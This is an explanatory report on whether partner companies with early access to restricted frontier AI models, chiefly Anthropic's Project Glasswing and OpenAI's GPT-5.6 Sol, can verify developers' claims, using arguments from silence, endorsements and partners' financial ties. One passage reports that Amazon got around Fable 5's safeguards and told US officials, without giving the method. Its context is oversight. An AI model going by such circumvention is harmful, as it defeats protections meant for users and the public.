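# Can sharing frontier AI models with partner companies verify what developers claim?

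## What partner access is and what a developer could misstate

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies often let a few outside businesses use a new model under contract, for their own work, before releasing it to the public. This is called partner access. The partners are customers and have no duty to inspect anything, but because they use the model, some of them might notice and say so if the developer made false claims about it. People disagree about how much that possibility keeps developers honest.

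This question mattered little for most earlier models, because anyone who doubted a developer's claims could soon try the model. In 2026, developers began giving leading models to selected firms first. In April, Anthropic announced a model that it did not plan to release generally, and in June, OpenAI gave its new flagship to about 20 customers before anyone else. While access is restricted, outsiders have only the developer's account and whatever the partners choose to add.

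### Project Glasswing

The best-known partner programme began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic judged it too useful to attackers for general release, so it gave access to eleven outside launch partners to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, an open-source software nonprofit. Over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them in the announcement.

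Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so partners could use the model heavily for free. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (short fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. According to the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks, partners could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and the fixes it could disclose. Partners would share information with each other where they could. Their confidentiality terms determine what they may tell the public.

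Eight weeks later, Anthropic roughly quadrupled the programme, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its initial 50 or so partners (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2 June 2026). Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, and many came from power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic chose the new partners based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose whom to protect, but not how one would choose a panel to judge an AI developer's claims.

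In mid-June Anthropic took two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on 26 June officials let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on both models four days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Work on the Glasswing expansion continued, but the department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

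By August, Mythos 5 had succeeded Mythos Preview in the programme, and Anthropic was planning less direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) said that security vendors would build the model into their own products. A customer of such a product might get a suggested patch but could not question the model, so they could find out whether the patch worked but little else.

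On 6 October Anthropic moved to tiered access. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, there are now three levels:

- Defense Access, for security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers.
- Red Team Access, for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences, with up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access, for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users each.

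Existing Glasswing members go into Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Applicants must attest to security controls, including background checks on staff. By default, Anthropic retains participants' data to watch for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A partner testing a doubtful claim would therefore usually do so on an account whose records the developer keeps.

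### GPT-5.6 Sol and the White House list

The US government's role in choosing partners dates from 2 June, the day of the Glasswing expansion, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 directed officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The framework would let a developer give the government such a model for up to 30 days before it went to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select those partners. The section expressly does not create a mandatory licence.

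OpenAI followed something close to this procedure before the framework existed. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated 26 June, OpenAI announced that at the government's request its new flagship would go first to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It also objected to making such a process the long-term default. Press accounts described a stronger government role. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, wrote that the government had approved roughly 20 partners by name. O'Brien noted that OpenAI had not published any of those names at the time.

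Quartz (2026) reported that the administration approved a broad launch and OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July, so outsiders had to rely on the partners for only thirteen days. The Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, saw the approval as evidence of a formal practice of government permission for frontier releases.

A week later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had taken over the choice of partners from the developers. According to these sources, the partner lists of Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, would now need explicit government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) also covers this account. A White House official told CNBC that the government gives no such approvals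 and that companies take part voluntarily. The word "voluntarily" is hard to take at face value, given that Anthropic had just spent weeks negotiating to get two models back online.

The resulting "trusted partner" list has remained obscure. Membership brings early access to the most advanced models, and companies want it badly, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about the programme outside the administration. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders can treat a lack of contradiction as evidence for a developer's claim only to the extent that they know who could have contradicted it. Glasswing's eleven launch partners were public from the first day, but Sol's first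 users were not.

A developer that chooses its own partners can favour friendly firms. An official government list makes that harder, but a partner on that list has to keep both the government and the developer happy.

### Partners, evaluators and government testers

Partner companies have a different job from each of two other groups that see a model early, and those two groups' jobs also differ. The three are easy to confuse because they may all use the same model in the same month.

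A partner company generally gets black-box access, meaning it can send the model inputs and read its outputs but does not see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its training or the developer's internal records. The developer asks the partner to do useful work, which in Glasswing meant finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The partner is not asked to assess the system card, and any public statement it makes about the model is a by-product of its work and subject to its contract.

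An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or claims and reports on them. Its access can range from black-box use to nearly that of an employee, if it is embedded with the developer. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reported evaluations of the model's welfare by an external research organisation and a clinical psychiatrist. It also gave the model to external groups to test for four risks: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic used the results in its overall risk assessment, but the card's description of this testing doesn't cover what the testers may publish. So an evaluator, unlike a partner, has a mandate to look for problems, but it may not be free to publish them. Evaluators will also need more access as models become more sophisticated, according to *Gatekeeping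 the Frontier* by the British defence think tank RUSI.

Government testers also have a mandate, and they answer to the state. Some of the external groups that tested Mythos Preview were government organisations. Under the June executive order, US agencies assess a model's cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark, under nondisclosure requirements, and share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The public may never see the results. Who gets to test can also depend on politics. In September the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, could examine them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October it had reversed a decision to block British testing, according to press reports relayed in *UK to call for AI security as White House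 reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

### Exaggeration and concealment

A developer can mislead in two ways, and partners stand in a different position towards each.

Exaggeration is claiming that a model is more capable, safer or more novel than it is. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had already turned up serious security flaws by the thousand, and that no major operating system or web browser was free of them. This would have been an exaggeration if the true number had been a few hundred, or if most of the flaws had been trivial. The example is hypothetical, but a company might be tempted to inflate this kind of claim because an impressive model helps attract investors. O'Brien noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both exploring stock market listings by June.

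Outsiders could check only part of the claim at launch. Anthropic described three cases whose flaws the software's maintainers had already patched, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for security. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the flaw's full description. When Anthropic releases a description, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Until then, the hash is no evidence that the flaw is real or severe. A partner could check more by running the model on its own code and examining the results. Anthropic reported that by June partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

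Concealment is withholding something that matters, such as a stronger internal model, an incident or an unfavourable test result. Anthropic's handling of Mythos is a mild example. Its staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, and the public learned that the model existed on 26 March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of the model, in a data store that anyone could search. Two security researchers found the files, and the company admitted "human error". Early-access customers were already trying the model by then, but the news came out through Anthropic's mistake rather than through them.

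For a month, Anthropic used its most capable model yet inside the company while the public judged the company by a weaker one, Claude Opus 4.6. This was not sinister, since companies often keep products quiet before launch and Anthropic was evidently preparing an announcement. But it required no false statement, so customers had nothing to contradict. A developer could hide a serious incident in the same way.

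### What the check needs

Informal verification is a check on a developer's claims that arises because outsiders could contradict those claims, even though nobody appointed the outsiders to check. Much of its appeal is that it costs the developer nothing extra and needs no new law or institution. It works only if at least one partner meets three conditions.

Partner access can expose a false claim only if the partner is able to see that it is false. A bank that scans its own code with a model can learn from that work whether the model finds real flaws there, but not whether the developer is holding back a stronger model.

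The partner must also want to report what it has seen. It might lose free credits, early access or a good commercial relationship by doing so, and most of the benefit would go to others. A firm that finds a model disappointing can stop using it without saying why.

Finally, the partner must be free to report what it finds. A confidentiality agreement, or a well-founded fear of losing access, can stop a firm from disclosing the truth even when it wants to.

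One partner is enough to check a claim if that partner meets all three conditions itself or passes what it knows to someone who can speak. Adding partners helps only if each new one has some chance of doing this. Adding firms that cannot see an internal model, for example, does not improve the check on it.

The report next describes three views of partner access. The first is that so many firms would notice a false claim that one of them would surely expose it. The second is that partners' endorsements prove little, and the third is that only assessors with inside access can verify anything. The report then presents the evidence on what partners can see, whether they want to speak and whether they are free to.

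## The view that partners would expose a false claim

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, almost nobody outside the company and its partners could run it, and some people concluded that Anthropic was lying. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and says he is not a cybersecurity expert, gave a full reply that same month in *Claude Mythos #2*. Much of his case rested on the major security firms, which were working with Anthropic. Because all of them said that the model and the danger were real, he wrote, "I believe that it is real."

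He also took the lack of any exposure as evidence that Anthropic was telling the truth, arguing that "if Anthropic was lying we would probably already know". He thought a blatant lie would be "common knowledge within months". In his view, it would permanently damage Anthropic's reputation and make its safety warnings harder to believe, for almost no lasting gain. He accepted that some people would remain doubtful, since "We will find out soon, either way."

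A commentator he quotes, who posts as spor, argued that if Anthropic was lying, then every company in Project Glasswing was lying on its behalf. Spor asked why rivals like Google and Microsoft would "lie about this and not call them out."

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI models, reached a similar conclusion on launch day from different evidence. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create buzz. But he had already begun collecting warnings from people who maintain important software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-written bug reports had recently gone from obvious junk to real findings. Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was spending hours a day on such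 reports, many of them very good. "There's enough smoke here that I believe there's a fire," Willison wrote. Neither maintainer was talking about Mythos, but their experience made Anthropic's claim less surprising, so Willison needed less evidence from the partners to believe it.

Mowshowitz said Anthropic had no incentive to lie, "certainly not outside of the margins", which leaves room for small exaggerations. The claim that a lie would bring no lasting gain is also questionable. Dawid Moczadło, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the launch a great hype machine for a company planning a stock market listing by the end of the year. An exaggeration could benefit the company if it went undetected until the listing. If Mowshowitz was right about the timing, a complete fabrication would have been exposed before then, but a smaller exaggeration might not have been.

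Moczadło mainly complained that Mythos was nothing new, because his team had already found unknown flaws in the Linux kernel with older models. Mowshowitz answered such critics by challenging them to find new flaws of the same quality using existing models and similar time and money, rather than by pointing to the partners. That seems right, because a partner that is happy with Mythos may never give an older model the same budget, and so may not notice if Anthropic overstates the difference between them.

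### Why a lie would be hard to keep up

The simplest reason to think partners would expose a false claim is that there are so many of them. If the model did not work, all of Glasswing's partners, about 50 at first and 200 from June, would have to keep quiet about it. If one credible firm spoke up, reporters would question the rest.

A partner's silence about a claim is stronger evidence when the partner is a rival of the developer. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) models what a listener should infer when a source says nothing. In the model, a source may be biased for or against a claim, but it may also have reasons to be accurate, such as a penalty for lying. A source that dislikes a claim will deny it if it believes the claim is false, but will keep quiet if it believes the claim is true, because denying it would mean lying. The silence of a knowledgeable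 opponent is therefore evidence that the claim is true. Google fits this description well because it sells competing models, while Amazon fits it less well because it is also a major investor in Anthropic.

The model implies that a friendly partner will endorse a claim it believes, so its silence suggests doubt. This is weak evidence, however, because companies say nothing about most of the products they use.

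Young and colleagues tested the model on 325 British participants, who read eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about tax reforms. The model's predictions accounted for about 98% of the variation in average judgements across the eight versions. Participants inferred more from silence when the politician was a finance minister rather than a junior politician who would know little, and when the question came in parliament, where lying was illegal. The study shows how people reason, but not how often they are right. The politicians in the dialogues also visibly declined to answer a direct question, whereas a company that never mentions Mythos may just have had no occasion to.

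Partners that do speak put their own reputations at risk. According to *Anthropic launches Glasswing AI cyber coalition with partners* (Salmon, 2026), the security company CrowdStrike assessed Mythos Preview before the launch. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said that Mythos "may be the most capable frontier model yet". If the model had been a sham, CrowdStrike's customers might well have wondered what else the company could not detect. But Kurtz argued that more capable AI needs more security, which CrowdStrike sells, so he also had a reason to talk up the model.

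Some evidence doesn't require trust in the partners. Willison looked for the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had described and found a fix in the project's public list of corrections, dated 25 March 2026, for a flaw that let malformed network packets crash the system. He then checked the source code's history and confirmed that the surrounding lines were about as old as Anthropic had claimed. Shakeel, another commentator in Mowshowitz's post, pointed out that several open-source maintainers had publicly said they had to patch flaws found by Mythos. Anthropic later reported that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

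Patches are hard to fake, but they do not show which model found the flaw, and few existed at launch. Mowshowitz noted that maintainers had patched less than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found. Julian Totzek-Hallhuber of Veracode, a security company outside the launch group, told the press that because access was so restricted, the results were "hard to test or validate in real environments".

A developer that expects to release a model later must also expect strangers to test its earlier claims. Anthropic said from the start that it eventually wanted users to deploy models of Mythos Preview's class at scale. Mowshowitz expected some form of wide access within the year, and the median forecast on the prediction market Manifold was around the start of September. Wide access came after two months. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic released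 Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on 9 June. After using it for two days, Willison called it "relentlessly proactive" and reported that it had found and fixed bugs in a library he had written years earlier.

Outsiders could now judge the model's general ability for themselves, but they were using a newer model with added safeguards, so they could not directly check Anthropic's April claims. The argument about danger also continued after the release. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus mocked Anthropic for selling to anyone a model that it had, two months earlier, called too dangerous to release.

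Events that same week suggest that partners will sometimes act against a developer. According to Axios, Amazon called US officials on 11 June to share a report on how it had got around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the concerns himself (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). These calls led to the directive that took Anthropic's two newest models offline.

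Amazon was both a launch partner and an investor, yet it still took the problem to officials. It did so privately, however, and the public learned of it from the press. Amazon's spokesperson would not discuss the details. Fable 5 was already on sale, so Amazon did not need a partner's privileges to find the problem. The episode is decent evidence that partners will complain to a government, but weaker evidence that they would publicly correct a false claim about a restricted model.

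### The argument from silence in numbers

People make an argument from silence when they infer that a claim is probably true because those in a position to contradict it have not done so. Whether the silence is informative depends on how likely someone was to speak up if the claim were false. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, the philosopher Sandy Goldberg gives the example of a sports fan who has heard nothing about a trade and can reasonably conclude that the team still has its star player. Goldberg also describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had barely covered it.

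Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this exact. In the odds form that Young and colleagues use, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the developer's claim is false before considering the partners' silence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of silence if the claim is false, divided by the probability of silence if it is true.

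Suppose that n firms have access, and that each would publicly contradict a false claim with probability q over the period in question. If the firms act independently, the probability that all of them stay silent about a false claim is (1 − q)ⁿ. Assume for simplicity that nobody contradicts a true claim. Silence is then certain when the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is also (1 − q)ⁿ.

A reader who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is false has prior odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. With eleven partners and q = 0.1, the probability that all stay silent about a false claim is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. If they all stay silent, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 0.31, or about 0.078, so the probability that the claim is false falls to about 7%. With 50 silent partners and the same q, it falls to about 0.1%, but if q is 0.01, it falls only to about 13%.

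The table gives the probability that the claim is false after every partner has stayed silent, if that probability was 20% beforehand. The number of partners in the bottom row is roughly the number in Glasswing after its June expansion.

| Number of partners (n) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 13% | 19% |
| 200 | under 0.001% | 3% | 17% |

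When q is small, doubling q, the chance that each firm speaks, has nearly the same effect as doubling n, the number of firms. In practice q matters more because its plausible range is wider. Glasswing grew from eleven named partners to about 200 organisations, a factor of eighteen, while reasonable estimates of q could range from 0.1 to 0.001, a factor of 100. Adding partners has no effect if q is zero, and at q = 0.01 it would take about 115 partners to match eleven at q = 0.1.

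One can think of q as the product of three probabilities: that a partner notices the falsehood, wants to report it and is free to. Suppose, for illustration, that half the partners would notice, a fifth of those would want to report it and a tenth of those would be free to. Then q = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Spor evidently had a much higher figure in mind for Google and Microsoft, which may be fair for an outright fabrication. If each of two rivals had an even chance of speaking up, their silence alone would lower the probability of a false claim from 20% to about 6%, slightly lower than with eleven firms at q = 0.1. This is probably the best version of the argument, since it needs only a couple of firms with the skill to notice a lie and a motive to expose it. It is much weaker for a modest exaggeration, which a rival might not notice or might not think worth a public quarrel.

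The value of q also grows as partners have longer to test a model and to speak. Anthropic said that many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the launch, which somewhat supports Mowshowitz's "already". The first users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had only thirteen days before the public could try it.

The assumption that nobody disputes a true claim is wrong, but it has little effect on the result. If each of eleven firms had a 2% chance of wrongly contradicting a true claim, the 7% in the first example would become about 9%.

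Whether the firms' silences are independent matters far more. *The Argument from Silence, Part 2* (2012), an essay on the biblical story of the empty tomb, calculates the probability that several sources are all silent by multiplying the probability that the first is silent by the probability that the second is silent given that the first is, and so on. The formula (1 − q)ⁿ assumes that each firm's silence makes the next firm's no more likely. If a single factor, such as a term in every partner's contract, keeps them all quiet, the silence of the other 49 adds little evidence to that of the first.

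Even a well-built argument of this kind is not proof. *Revisiting the Argument from Silence* reports Lange's conclusion that such arguments are only ever suggestive. The 0.1% in the table is only as reliable as the guess that q is 0.1, and no one has measured q for Glasswing.

### Endorsement is different from silence

Mowshowitz relied on partners' statements as well as their silence. Silence can have many causes, but a firm that endorses a claim has chosen to speak, and others can hold it to what it said.

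Microsoft (2026) gave one of the more useful endorsements. It tested an early snapshot of Mythos Preview on CTI-REALM, its own benchmark of how well AI agents develop ways to detect attacks, and reported "substantial improvements relative to prior models". Microsoft competes with Anthropic and chose the test itself. It had also made the benchmark open source, so others could later run it on any model they could access.

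The same arithmetic applies to endorsements. If a firm would endorse a true claim half the time and a false one 5% of the time, its endorsement cuts the probability that the claim is false from 20% to about 2%. That is stronger evidence than silence from eleven firms at q = 0.1. But if the firm would endorse a false claim 40% of the time, perhaps because praise carries no risk for it or helps its own sales, the probability falls only to about 17%.

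Joining the programme is weaker evidence than an endorsement. Spor thought that the companies had practically gone on record by taking part, but in Anthropic's announcement, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, Pat Opet, did not vouch for the model. He called the project an opportunity to evaluate new tools "on our own terms" and promised "a rigorous, independent approach" to deciding how to proceed. A bank may reasonably join a programme like this to find out whether the claims are true. Many of the 40 or so organisations that Anthropic did not name at launch may have joined for the same reason.

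### Why the argument is weaker for concealment

When a developer hides something, its partners may not know there is anything to report. Young and colleagues illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small for anyone to detect. Nobody would report seeing the teapot even if it were there, so the lack of reports is no evidence either way.

Most partners are unlikely to know about an incident inside the developer's offices or a stronger model that it has not shared. If each of 50 firms had a 0.1% chance of exposing a false claim (q = 0.001), their silence would lower a 20% suspicion only to 19%. Even a rival such as Google cannot expose a problem it doesn't know about, and a partner doesn't risk its reputation by failing to mention one. A later release might expose a hidden defect in the model, but it would not reveal that the developer had suppressed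 a test result or withheld a better model.

A dispute over Fable 5 in June shows that outside criticism can depend on the developer's own disclosure. Anthropic had built in safeguards that affected requests about developing frontier AI models, and users could not see when these were operating. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible, according to a Wired report that Willison relayed. Critics could object because Anthropic had described the policy in its system card. If it had left the passage out, a customer who got a poor answer might have concluded that the model was bad at the task.

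Mowshowitz recognized this limit. He expected companies to use their best models for longer before the public could try them, which would leave outsiders knowing less about what was going on. He also thought the biggest dangers would come from models used inside the companies.

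## The view that partner endorsements prove little

Many writers on AI and security thought outsiders had learned very little from the launch and its list of partners. They complained that nobody independent could check Anthropic's results, and that the companies vouching for the model stood to gain from its success. Few of them accused Anthropic of inventing the results.

### What outsiders could not check

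In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, an early response to the launch, Gary Marcus said he had not been able to use the model. He guessed that Mythos was "probably not as bad as they say" and referred readers to a thread by Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, for the reasons. He also quoted a friend in cybersecurity, who paraphrased Anthropic's message as "we have this powerful model, but you can’t evaluate it yourself". The friend believed some of the results but could not tell under what conditions Mythos had found the flaws or how much people had helped it.

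Any restricted release creates this problem, whatever the developer intends. Independent researchers build their reputations by finding weaknesses in claims like these, but a developer has no particular reason to include them in a programme for the owners of important software.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a prominent security researcher, and David Lie compared the announcement of Mythos to a "highlight reel". Anthropic had said that security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity ratings 89% of the time. If random, a sample of that size is big enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within about five percentage points. But Schneier and Lie wanted to know how often Mythos flagged sound code as vulnerable before anyone filtered its output. That rate matters because if a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people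 still have to sort them.

Schneier and Lie also worried that the launch partners were likely to see Mythos at its best. Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and widely used open-source projects, and the partners make much of that software. They could therefore honestly praise Mythos without knowing how it would do on a medical device or a regional bank's systems. Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to let these vendors patch first, but said that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of a whole research community. Anthropic's June expansion into power, water and healthcare partly met this objection.

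The essay called Anthropic's decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness". Schneier was more critical in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, saying the company was persuading people of an "amazing step change in capability" when the evidence suggested it might not be one.

The most detailed of these critiques is flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, posted on a security blog six days after the launch. It goes through the 244-page system card, which has seven pages on cybersecurity. The card never gives the number of flaws that made the headlines, and it uses the word "thousands" only once, for transcripts that Anthropic reviewed in a different test. It also doesn't list the flaws or give a false-alarm rate. Anthropic had a good reason to keep most of the flaws secret, since the software's owners had not yet fixed them, but it could have published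 totals and error rates without helping an attacker.

The post then objects that none of the partner statements it quotes from the launch page names a bug, a product or a patch. It argues that the partners endorsed the project without vouching for any result. This is a little unfair to Microsoft, which reported an improvement on its own benchmark, but it describes most of the quotes well.

flyingpenguin goes too far, however, in treating the failure of Microsoft's security chief to confirm any flaws in Windows as "the loudest data point against the entire launch". Microsoft would hardly announce unpatched flaws in Windows whether or not Mythos had found any. Its silence on that point is about equally likely either way, so it is no better as evidence against Anthropic than as evidence for it.

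### True claims that are framed to sell

Sceptics may think a developer's claim is false, or that it is true but presented to impress. Partners might expose a false claim, but they have little reason to correct a true one that is presented too flatteringly, and the sceptics' best examples are of this second kind.

In one test, Anthropic asked its models to turn 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox browser, found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4%. But Anthropic ran the test on a stand-in for part of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's main defences, and the browser's makers had already fixed the flaws. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

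*Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the commentator Rob Wiblin had repeated the 72% figure without these details, but they all come from Anthropic's own system card. The 72.4% is accurate, so a partner who knew about the 4.4% could at most have complained about the emphasis.

Some of the exaggeration came from people repeating Anthropic's claim. Anthropic wrote that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". Schneier and Lie described thousands of flaws "across every major operating system and browser", which sounds like a considerably stronger claim. A reader of Schneier's blog objected to that wording. The partners had no duty to correct other people's summaries, and Anthropic benefited from the error.

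Cal Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown University, noted in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that the ability to find unknown flaws was not new, since Anthropic had already announced that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500. On a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport called solid incremental progress. It would be just as accurate to say that Mythos failed about half as often, on 16.9% of the tasks instead of 33.4%. No partner could refute either description by using the model.

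Newport concluded that people should "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until someone independent verifies them. He did not quite follow his own rule, because he used the two benchmark scores from Anthropic to argue that Mythos was nothing special. The sceptics who cite the 4.4% do the same. It seems more sensible to discount a company's boasts heavily and its awkward admissions much less, since it gains nothing by making up the admissions. Newport and Schneier also relied on a disputed experiment in which small public models recognised some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

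In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus wrote that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played", but he still considered the demonstration a real proof of concept and a reason to get regulation in order.

*Against Credulous AI Hype* argues more generally that because every major release involves billions of dollars, readers should treat the accompanying documents as advertising for customers and investors. The post adds that this "does not mean that everything reported is false". It also suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to build excitement about a model that was not ready to sell, ahead of its stock market listing.

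One commenter objected that companies do not usually advertise by calling their product dangerous, or by admitting mistakes that outsiders could hardly have found. Another argued, much as Mowshowitz did, that Anthropic would be "found out very quickly" if it was lying. These are good replies to the charge of fabrication, but they have much less force against the charge of flattering emphasis, because flattering numbers that are true never have to be retracted. The listing came in November, when Anthropic (2026) closed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in all.

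If no partner would speak up about a selective but accurate claim, q is zero, and readers cannot infer from the partners' silence whether the presentation is misleading.

### The partners' financial ties

The sceptics' other main complaint is about who the partners are. In late April, Schestowitz (2026), in *Latest Example of False Marketing by Anthropic*, relayed a newsletter's count that five of Glasswing's eleven launch partners were investors in Anthropic. The newsletter added that JPMorgan was the lead underwriter of its share offering, meaning the bank in charge of selling the shares. Company filings and statements give a more detailed picture:

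- **Amazon** would own 14.7% of Anthropic after the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon Web Services is also Anthropic's main cloud provider.
- **Google** would own 13.7%, including about $10 billion of shares that it agreed to buy alongside the offering. It sells Anthropic computing power too.
- **Microsoft** committed up to $5 billion in November 2025, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to a table of company statements in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).
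- **NVIDIA** committed up to $10 billion at the same time.
- **Broadcom** leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The agreement took effect on 31 March, a week before the Glasswing launch.

Fortune (2026) also lists the first four as backers. The newsletter's fifth investor may have been Cisco, whose venture arm took part in Anthropic's March 2025 funding round. Broadcom's agreement makes it a lender.

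The newsletter was wrong about JPMorgan's role. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* that Goldman Sachs led the offering with Morgan Stanley and twenty other banks. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that JPMorgan was also involved.

Three of the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell Anthropic's Claude models on their cloud platforms. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The platforms keep a fee, so they earn more when customers believe that Claude is good. The suppliers of computing power also need Anthropic to keep growing, or it will struggle to pay them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

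For the other four launch partners, Apple, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation, these sources show no investment, supply deal, resale arrangement or role in the share offering. Mowshowitz based much of his case on the word of security firms, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are the security firms among the eleven. Their endorsements are therefore less compromised than the newsletter's count suggests, although both companies have security products to sell.

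The sums are large enough to affect what an investor says in public. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion before the offering. At that price, a 14.7% stake is worth about $140 billion, and a public statement that cut Anthropic's value by 5% would cost Amazon about $7 billion on paper.

Even with a stake in Anthropic, Amazon has every reason to find out the truth and raise it privately, because it would lose far more if a lie were exposed later. It did something like this in June when it took its findings about Fable 5 to US officials. Amazon and Google also cannot easily discipline Anthropic through shareholder votes, because their shares generally carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of such shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

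How much these ties should change a reader's estimate depends on how many partners lack them. In the earlier example, eleven independent partners each had a 10% chance of exposing a false claim, and their silence cut a 20% suspicion to 7%. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and JPMorgan would never speak, the silence of the other four cuts the suspicion only to 14%. Among Glasswing's first 50 or so partners, losing those seven hardly matters, because the silence of the remaining 43 would still cut it to about 0.3%. Adding partners without ties would therefore solve the problem if the ties were its only cause.

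### One cause that silences everyone

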